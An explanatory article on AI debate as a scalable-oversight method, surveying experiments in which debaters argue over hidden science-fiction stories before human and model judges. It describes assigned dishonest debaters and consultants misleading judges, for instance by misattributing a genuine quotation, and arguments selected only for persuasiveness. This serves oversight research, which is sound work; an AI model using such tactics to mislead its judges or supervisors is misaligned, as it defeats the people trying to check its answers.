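# Information gaps as a stand-in for capability gaps in AI debate experiments

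## Why debate experiments need an artificial gap

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, usually a human, decides which has won. It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Debate is meant for cases where they cannot, because a rater who would have missed a flaw may still recognise it when the opposing system, which has an incentive to find it, points it out.

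In most of the best-known debate experiments, the debaters need not be any cleverer than the judge. Their advantage is that they have read something the judge has not, usually a short story. The original proposal, however, was meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the rules of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

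In this version the debaters pick their own answers and may pick the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. The game is also mainly a training method. Copies of a model play it against each other many times, as game-playing systems do with Go, and afterwards a user can ask the model for an answer without a debate.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that a debater trained to win will find honesty the best strategy.

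Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and if the debate stopped there, Bob would win. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and many relevant facts, such as the quality of the beaches, never come up. The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch. When both debaters are strong, the branch they follow is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals plays better Go by watching one game between them.

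### A judge short of computation

Irving and colleagues made the intuition precise using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one debater may give it a piece of evidence x to check, it can settle the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to verify once someone has found them. If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle any question q that amounts to asking whether there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions the judge can settle.

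When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the layers add up to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate produces the right answer.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of roughly 10^30 numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the wrong part, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. With some addition and subtraction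 and one primality test, the judge has caught a lie about a quantity it could never have computed. If Alice's original total was true, Bob has no winning reply.

The judge in this argument sees the question and every statement the debaters make. It may look at any of the 10^30 numbers, but it doesn't have enough computation to work through them all. The theorem therefore concerns what later sections call a capability gap, a difference in what the debaters and the judge can work out from the same material. It does not require an information gap, which is a difference in what they are allowed to see.

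Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result also assumes optimal play, which no trained model achieves. Theoretical work on the protocol has continued, including *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

The 2018 proposal does include hidden material elsewhere, because some questions come with too much context to show a person, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the whole internet. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of this context, provided they cannot fake what they reveal. A debate about whether a coin landed heads, for example, isn't useful if the coin is never shown.

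### What a test requires

In a debate experiment, someone must know the right answers in order to score the judge. The judge must be unable to find those answers alone, or the debate has nothing to add. The debaters must be able to find them, or they can't help the judge.

In 2018 the last requirement was the obvious obstacle, since most AI systems were weaker than the people who would judge them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) raised the same difficulty. Stronger models remove it but make scoring harder, because we can't tell whether a judge was right to accept an answer that nobody can check. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, described the problem in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* as wanting to measure improvement on tasks where we do not know what improvement would look like.

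The standard solution is called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to produce work that matches the more capable group's judgment. Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had been trained on a great deal of medical text but was as likely to imitate a stranger on the internet as a doctor. A forum post, *AI alignment prize suggestion*, describes a programming version. Expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program then look for a process that does equally well.

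In the setup Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts may use the model in any way they like but may take no help from the experts, not even material the experts wrote earlier. The experts judge only at the end whether the non-experts succeeded. The non-experts are in a position everyone may one day occupy, relying on a capable system they cannot fully trust and have no sure way to check, but in the experiment the experts can catch their mistakes. Researchers can therefore keep revising a method until non-experts get things right on the first attempt across many tasks, which gives some reason to trust the method where no expert exists.

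Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. One of the two tasks was MMLU, a set of exam questions, many of them specialised. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

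The trial also showed how hard it is to find a natural capability gap. Each task had five participants, one of whom turned out not to need help. That person scored 84% unaided on the exam questions, against 57% for the rest, and the outlier on the timed stories scored 89%, against 49%. Both outliers also outperformed the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them from the results because, if they were included, the model would no longer fall between two levels of human ability.

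The time limit is a different handicap from not knowing medicine or law, because participants who ran out of time could have answered the questions with another half hour. A reader commenting under Cotra's post had suggested this shortcut of taking people who can do the task and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. It is inexpensive and works with almost any task. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took it further by letting the judge see only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose to reveal. They describe their design as a variant of sandwiching, with skilled human debaters standing in for powerful future AI systems.

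The value of such an experiment depends on whether its results carry over to models that outperform every human at a task, which the experiment can't test. Cotra considered that stage, when no expert remains to form the top of the sandwich. She tentatively assumed that techniques that had helped weaker people match stronger ones would have a good chance of still working, though she was very unsure what the stage would look like. Her assumption is more plausible when the judge's handicap in the experiment resembles the one people will actually have. But judges facing a much more capable system may lack something other than the specific information that judges lack when they haven't read a story.

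### Pixels, then passages

The first debate experiment, which Irving and colleagues built in 2018, already used an information gap, before the hidden-story experiments of 2023. They said explicitly that they used debaters who knew more than the judge because they could not easily arrange for debaters who thought better.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters saw the entire image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both announced their digit at the start and then took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The debaters could choose pixels to mislead but could not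 misreport them.

Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This test was harder on the honest debater than a single choice between two digits, because the liar got nine tries at every image, one for each false digit, and won if any of them worked. But the liar had to announce its digit in advance. When it could leave the digit open and win on any wrong guess by the judge, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were also close to ideal players, search programs that tried out thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge network directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether trained models would argue as well.

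Irving and colleagues also played a version among humans. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each reveal a single pixel to a judge who could not see the picture. They played only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie. They suggested a similar game using a Wikipedia page that the judge had not seen, with a limit of one revealed word. The unseen page would model capabilities that the judge lacked, much as hidden text does in later experiments. Before those experiments, Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

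Experiments soon moved from images to text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used multiple-choice questions about short passages from English exams. They assigned an agent to each possible answer, and each agent picked the sentences from the passage that would most raise a judge model's confidence in the agent's answer. The judge read those sentences in place of the passage. The agents could only quote, not write arguments, but Perez and colleagues noted that this can be seen as a form of debate.

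Human readers then acted as judges. On RACE, one of the two sets of exam questions, readers who saw none of the passage chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. When the best agent supported the right answer with one sentence quoted from the passage, readers chose it 74.6% of the time. When the agent supported a wrong answer the same way, readers chose that answer 31.1% of the time. Right answers were easier to support, but one well-chosen, genuine quotation also roughly doubled how often readers chose a given wrong answer.

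When agents for all the answers competed, readers saw about a fifth of the passage and kept about 90% of the accuracy they had with all of it. On DREAM, the other set of questions, readers reached 83.8% accuracy with the best agents, compared with 93.0% with the full passage and 43.3% with none of it. Most of this improvement came from seeing relevant text at all, since a much simpler method, which picked the sentences most similar to the question without favoring any answer, already brought readers to 79.1%. One of the competing agents did worse than that, at 75.0%. Whenever a judge starts without the material, some of the apparent benefit of argument may likewise come from reading part of the text.

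### Three ways to set up the gap

By 2024, language models were good enough to do the debating themselves, and experimenters could choose what kind of disadvantage to give the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) distinguished three set-ups in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Set-up | Example from Khan and colleagues | What debate has to beat |
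|---|---|---|
| Information gap | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, but the judge cannot see the text that the question is about | Consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer, the correct one half the time |
| Capability gap | GPT-4-Turbo debaters and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, all with the same material | The weaker model answering alone, with the help of worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
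| No gap | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, all with the same material | GPT-4-Turbo answering alone, with the same kinds of help |

The standards in the last column are not equally demanding. Khan and colleagues compare debate with another way of getting information from an expert, because a judge without the text can do little alone. A judge who has all the material can make a serious attempt at the question without help, so debate has to improve on that answer.

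Khan and colleagues tried all three set-ups and found that debate reliably helped the judge only under an information gap. They chose it for their main experiments partly for practical reasons. A judge who can see the text may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, so hiding the text makes the judge rely on the debaters. An information gap also let them use the strongest available model as the judge, which mattered because they found that trivial features of an argument easily misled weaker models. They acknowledged a limitation, which is that the strong and weak parties in their experiment differ only in access to information, while future models may be stronger than their supervisors in reasoning or some other skill.

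## How a hidden-text debate is run

Khan and colleagues took much of their design from Michael and colleagues, and both teams took their stories and questions from the same reading test.

### The stories and the questions

For *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues built a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming or searching for a keyword. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, with four options each. One question, reprinted in *L-Eval* (2023), is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with Tate. The right answer is that he expected a reward, and the other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, respected Tate, or had no plan for his life.

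Two groups of readers then tried every question. Five timed readers read the question and the options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three to five readers had no time limit. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of the untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which makes up half of the final set. When new readers answered a sample of HARD questions with unlimited time, their majority vote was right on 89.1% of them.

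Both debate teams used only HARD questions about public-domain science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. The unhurried readers had also recorded how much of the text each question required. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two, since one quotation might settle them, and Khan and colleagues set a similar threshold. Khan and colleagues also required that every unhurried reader find the question unambiguous and that the writer's intended answer match the one most readers chose. For their human judges they could use only one question per story, because a judge in a second debate about the same story would already know some of the plot, and this left 200 questions.

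These filters select questions that are hard for someone who has only 45 seconds with the story but fairly easy for someone who has read it. The relevant part of the text is also often short, which suits a debate in which the judge sees only excerpts. Readers rated 81.3% of HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% as needing a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* likewise reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions.

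A debate needs two answers, so the experimenters reduced the four options to the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong option that the unhurried readers most often chose as the most tempting. A plausible wrong answer matters especially when the debaters are language models. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend something plainly false, even when told not to. A concession gives the judge the right answer without testing debate. Long stories help because they usually contain lines that seem to support the distractor.

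Fiction keeps the judge from relying on prior knowledge. A judge may remember how a real war ended but can't work out from general knowledge why Syme took the mission. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out with model judges, because the stories are public and a model may have seen them in training. Michael and colleagues warned about this, though all their judges were human.

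### Sides, turns and length limits

The two teams ran their debates differently, as the table shows.

| | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues' main experiment) | Model debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | People | People or language models |
| Number of rounds | As many as the judge wants | Three |
| Order of speaking | Opening statements at the same time, then in turn | Both at the same time in every round |
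| Limit for each debater per round | 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation | 150 words |
| Judge's part before the verdict | Comments and questions after each round | None, or questions after each round in an "interactive" version |
| Verdict | A probability for each answer | A probability from people, a choice of answer from models |

Michael and colleagues assign the sides at random, and the judge records an estimate before anyone argues. The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. If they took turns here, the first speaker could frame the dispute, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could tailor a false argument to what the honest one had already said. After the openings they take turns, which makes the argument easier to follow. The judge sees each round's two speeches only after both are submitted, because dishonest debaters often take longer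 to write and the delay would reveal which debater is dishonest.

The judge comments after every round and decides when the debate ends. In early trials, Michael and colleagues kept the judge silent and let the debaters decide when to stop. Honest debaters tended to stop too soon because they knew the story and overestimated how clear their case was to someone who didn't. The judge has to work out which answer the question writer marked as correct. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest people sometimes misread a story.

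Khan and colleagues give both models the same instructions, apart from the answer each must defend, and tell neither whether its answer is correct. The instructions suggest making a case in the first round, attacking the opponent's case in the second and answering criticism in the third. Each model can reason privately before it writes. For the strongest debaters, the software generates 16 versions of each argument, and another model that cannot see the story picks the most persuasive one.

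The length limits keep the debaters from showing the judge the whole story. The stories in Michael and colleagues' debates averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters quoting 250 characters each could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story per round. Khan and colleagues also wanted strict limits because model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Model judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page, so the team had them judge every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

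### Checking quotations

The judge can't read the story, so a debater who could invent passages would be very hard to beat. Khan and colleagues therefore have the debaters put quotations between special markers. Software checks whether each marked quotation appears as an unbroken string in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it as verified or unverified. It doesn't check words in ordinary quotation marks, which the judge is instructed to treat as unverified too. Debaters may still describe the plot in their own words, truthfully or not. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge sees the verified quotations highlighted in the speeches and also listed in story order.

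Labels help only if the judge uses them. Khan and colleagues tested this by editing finished transcripts so that one debater's verified quotations were marked as unverified. With their early instructions to the judge model, its accuracy hardly changed, whichever debater's quotations were edited. After they made the instructions stricter, accuracy dropped when the correct debater's quotations were marked as unverified and stayed high when the incorrect debater's were.

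String matching confirms that a quote's words are in the story, but not who speaks them or what they mean in context. In one of Khan and colleagues' published debates, the question is what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are visitors from different planets who compare jobs. Paul is looking into human flesh as a source of protein, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's line accurately but attributed it to Paul. The honest debater kept repeating Paul's line, which didn't show who was speaking either, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. The next sentence of the story would probably have settled the question, because in it Paul complains that the tourist trade could spoil good meat.

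### The judge's score

Michael and colleagues score their judges by the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is zero. Suppose a judge continues twice and ends with 90% on one answer. If that answer is correct, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. If it is wrong, the judge has given only 10% to the correct answer, and the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or about −3.42. A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores exactly −1.

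Because the score is logarithmic, judges get the highest expected score by reporting what they actually believe. For example, a judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% has an expected score of −0.88 before the length penalty. If the same judge reports 99%, the expected score falls to about −2.00, because the score is much lower in the 30% of cases where the judge is wrong.

The 0.05 penalty discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have read much of the story. It is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to raise that to 92%, since the expected score improves by about 0.07. Debaters receive log₂ of the final probability on their own answer, with no penalty for length. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose might have done better by losing quickly. The scores determine leaderboard places, but judges are paid by the hour regardless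 of score.

### What debate has to beat

The lowest comparison is the unaided judge, who sees the question and the two answers but neither the story nor any arguments. Hiding the story puts this judge near chance, which is 50% with two answers. Khan and colleagues measured about 48% for model judges and 60% for people. The model score also suggests that the models weren't remembering the stories from training. As in Perez and colleagues' experiment, almost any relevant excerpt should improve on the unaided judge's accuracy, so this comparison is easy to beat.

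The full-text judge, at the other end, reads the story and answers without a debate. Khan and colleagues' strongest model judge scored 92.5% this way. They had no human full-text judges, so they used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had found for people on HARD questions, which they considered a low estimate for their more carefully filtered set. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling by asking debaters after each debate whether the official answer was right. The debaters called about 10% of the answers arguable and about 3% wrong or probably wrong, from which the researchers inferred a limit of about 92.5% for their questions. Debate is unlikely to do much better than a judge who has read everything, so full-text accuracy mainly shows how much room there is for improvement.

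The main comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for the correct answer half the time. The judge can question this expert but doesn't know whether the assigned answer is correct. Both teams doubled the consultant's length limit so that one consultant could write as much per round as two debaters. The judge gets a similar amount of text and access to the same kind of evidence as in a debate, but no opponent points out what the consultant has omitted.

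Consultancy is easier for debate to beat because consultants sometimes have to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly 50% of the time, however much the consultants knew. In a debate, someone always argues for the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to say whatever convinces the rater, but they acknowledge that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time.

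Khan and colleagues' model judge answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, so a similar model acting as consultant and free to choose its side would presumably pick the correct answer about nine times in ten. A judge who simply trusted that consultant would do better than the model judges did with debate, provided the consultant answered honestly. A win for debate over consultancy is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps when the expert may be lying, but much weaker evidence that debate beats simply asking a model for its answer. Later experiments tested that second comparison with a variant called open consultancy.

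### Performance gap recovered

To put the results of different judges on one scale, Khan and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the unaided judge and the full-text judge that a protocol closes:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (full text − unaided)

Khan and colleagues' model judges were about 48% accurate unaided, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore gained 27.6 of a possible 44.5 percentage points, or 62% of the gap. The figure was about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. A protocol that leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged scores zero on this measure, and one that lowers it scores below zero.

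The measure is fairly stable here because the two ends are 44.5 points apart, so an error of one point in debate accuracy changes the result by only about 2 percentage points. If the judge could score 85% unaided, the gap would be 7.5 points, and the same error would change the result by about 13 percentage points. This sensitivity is a problem for experiments in which the judge sees everything.

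### One debate, round by round

Michael and colleagues published a debate about a story called *The Cool War*, together with a consultancy on the same question. They chose the pair to show debate succeeding where consultancy failed, so it illustrates the procedure, not the usual result. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

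In the opening round, A quoted a passage in which the police have arrested two Cuban agents and found a cache of weapons, and the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." B's quote seems to answer the question directly, and the judge moved to 70% for B, partly because the judge mistakenly thought A's evidence never mentioned arms. The judge asked A whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov and why an ambulance kept coming up, and asked B for more of the conversation with the Cubans.

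A pointed out that the first quotation did mention small arms. A also quoted Pashkov describing himself as "short and fat" when asked his size for a hospital gown, and explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance to switch places with an American colonel. B cited the Cold War alliance between the Soviet Union and Cuba and quoted more friendly talk from the sale. The judge admitted the mistake about the arms, moved to 60% for A, and asked how exactly Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

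In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice he took from the Cubans onto the front seat of a stolen car, and a later passage reporting that someone had found the car with the invoice inside. A added that these events come after the conversation B kept quoting. B finally quoted more of it, including a line in which an invoice on the Cubans' table ends up in Pashkov's pocket, which fits A's account. The judge noted that B had not contested any of A's evidence and ended the debate at 99% for A. With two continuations, the judge's score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11.

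B's main quotation, in which Pashkov says he favours trouble near the United States, was genuine. But he says this to people he is about to betray, and the judge learned about the betrayal only because A had a reason to bring it up.

In the consultancy, a single expert argued for B's answer to a different judge and relied on the same line. The consultant even quoted the sentence about the invoice going into Pashkov's pocket, without commenting on it, and never mentioned the stolen car. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer, the consultant brought up the Cubans' arrest and said it would be hard to argue convincingly. The judge asked for the opening of the story, then its ending, then evidence of Pashkov's real intentions. After eleven speeches from the consultant, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability. The ten continuations reduced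 the score by 0.50, to about −1.82. The judge would have scored −1 by stopping at the start and answering 50%.

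## What debates over a hidden text found

The debate about *The Cool War* comes from a New York University research group that had already tried debate on QuALITY twice. In those earlier experiments, the judges could look at the story, and the arguments did not help them.

### Arguments alongside an open story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, two writers worked separately, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. Each wrote up to 500 characters and picked one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

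The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question to scroll through or search the entire story. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the text. When the time ran out, the story disappeared and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Each worker rotated between three versions of the task, which offered the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments.

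Judges were more accurate when they were given the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that people who read the whole story found the most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

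Judges who received arguments took only three seconds longer at the median than judges who didn't, although the two arguments could total as many as 1,000 characters. They must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading, but they did about as well as the workers who read them. A longer time limit probably wouldn't have changed much, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

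Samuel Bowman, who led the group, discussed the result in a research forum post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022). He explained that reading time was standing in for expertise, and that the aim was to get reliable answers from people who hadn't spent the 20 minutes or so needed to read the story. He treated the failure as only very slight evidence that debate is hard to use in practice. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and wrote that a failure there would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments, was less hopeful about debates over stories in general. Her debaters often could not say which words had given them an impression of what a text implied, so they could not defend that impression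 in a debate. But she guessed that the problem in this case was that the debates were too short.

The group then added a second turn. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. Each time, they had up to five minutes and access to the whole story. Only the judges in the first experiment were limited to 90 seconds, though Michael and colleagues later described both experiments that way.

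Judges could also abstain. Under a payment scheme that made abstaining worthwhile below 60% confidence, judges who had seen both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. A second scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, which reduced the share of wrong answers to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. Arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either scheme.

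Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, every category averaged above seven, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they opposed. The comparison was demanding, however, because the arguments had to improve on quotations that people had already chosen and anything else a judge could find in the story. After the second failure, Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or with such limits on time and discussion. The group's next experiment kept the task and removed those limits.

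### People debating people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to both debate and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, all with human judges who could not see the story. People argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 in the other 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

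With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The p-value was 0.04, so a difference this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. Adjusting for who was judging raised it to 0.0487. By a standard calculation from the number of sessions, the true advantage of debate could be roughly zero to 20 percentage points. The two conditions also did not run fully in parallel, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June, after some of the participants had changed. On its own, this result is modest evidence that an opponent helps.

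Debates were also more efficient than consultancies, lasting 2.7 rounds on average and revealing 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8%. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Consultancy judges would have done better by stopping at the start with 50% on each answer, which scores −1, because the penalty for extra rounds outweighed what they learned.

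Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges asked them for contrary evidence but often failed to get it. In debates, the honest side sometimes missed useful evidence and judges sometimes ended them too soon, so Michael and colleagues expected more skilled participants to do better. Two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Bowman was more cautious in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, because reaching 84% accuracy took many months of intensive work and there might be few easy improvements left on QuALITY.

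Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, and neither figure differed detectably from the results with human experts. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges gave it 1.6 on a five-point scale for engaging with the opponent's arguments, and gave human debaters 2.5.

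GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest but only 74% of the time when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell a consultant is dishonest when it lies clumsily, but an honest consultant has no equally clear way to remove their suspicion.

Accuracy in debate was higher with skilled humans than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), while accuracy in consultancy was lower (74% versus 80%). If better experts make debate more reliable and consultancy less so, debate should become more valuable as AI systems improve. But neither difference was statistically significant, and humans differ from GPT-4 in more than debating skill.

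### What changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones had not. Judges could not skim the story, they could ask questions, and they could continue the debate for as long as they wanted, so debaters always had to expect another reply. The researchers made all three changes at once and did not test them separately.

Besides hiding the story, the researchers removed the time limit and replaced the freelance writers with competitive debaters. Judges could now study the arguments for as long as they liked, and each debater defended their own case from beginning to end. In the two-turn experiment, new writers had replied to arguments that other people had written months before.

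The baselines also differed. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations and some access to the story, while Michael and colleagues tested in 2023 whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying. They did not test judges who saw quotations without arguments. Debate could beat consultancy and still add nothing to a good selection of quotations, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

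### Models debating before people and models

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and got a clearer result. Their main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't select by accuracy because a real supervisor wouldn't have the correct answers. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

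| Experts and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

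The advantage of debate for human judges was about ten points, as with human debaters, but the evidence was stronger. The p-value was 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they could ask questions during the exchange. Khan and colleagues had earlier run several smaller experiments with different prompts, models and argument lengths. Across these and the main experiment, human accuracy in debates with finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy each time they compared the two. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a course project, Fleming reports reproducing the benefit of debate with very little computing power and without selecting arguments for persuasiveness.

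The share of the performance gap that human judges recovered is less certain. Debate closed 28 of the 29 percentage points between unaided judges, at 60%, and judges with the full text, at 89%. But the 60% came from a separate set of 24 questions, and the 89%, taken from Pang and colleagues, is a low estimate. If full-text judges could have scored 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

Debate helped model judges more than human judges, raising their accuracy 22 points above consultancy, mainly because the models did so badly with a single expert. Accuracy in consultancy equals 50% plus half the difference between how often the judge believes correct consultants and how often the judge believes incorrect ones. The model judges' 54% accuracy therefore means they believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. For human judges, at 78%, the difference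 was 56 points. People were much better at noticing that a lone expert might be misleading them, so debate improved their accuracy less.

Khan and colleagues also combined verdicts from several people who had each read a separately generated transcript on the same question. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also raised accuracy in consultancy, but not to the level of debate. The researchers could not tell whether pooling mostly corrected careless judging or compensated for debates in which the correct side had argued badly.

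These percentages are all for models from 2023, when GPT-4-Turbo was one of the strongest debaters available. Current models are far more capable.

### When debaters become more persuasive

Training by debate would reward models for winning, so it matters what happens to the judge as debaters get better at it. A debater could win more often by making true answers clearer or false ones more convincing. Khan and colleagues studied this without training any models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model chooses from N versions of each argument, and varied N.

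The selecting model acts as the judge. It reads each version next to a placeholder in which the opponent only asserts that it is right, and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. The software keeps the version with the highest probability. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the method selects only for what will convince the judge. The number of versions, N, ranged from 1 to 32. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to another model's critique, but this improved their win rate less than choosing among many versions did.

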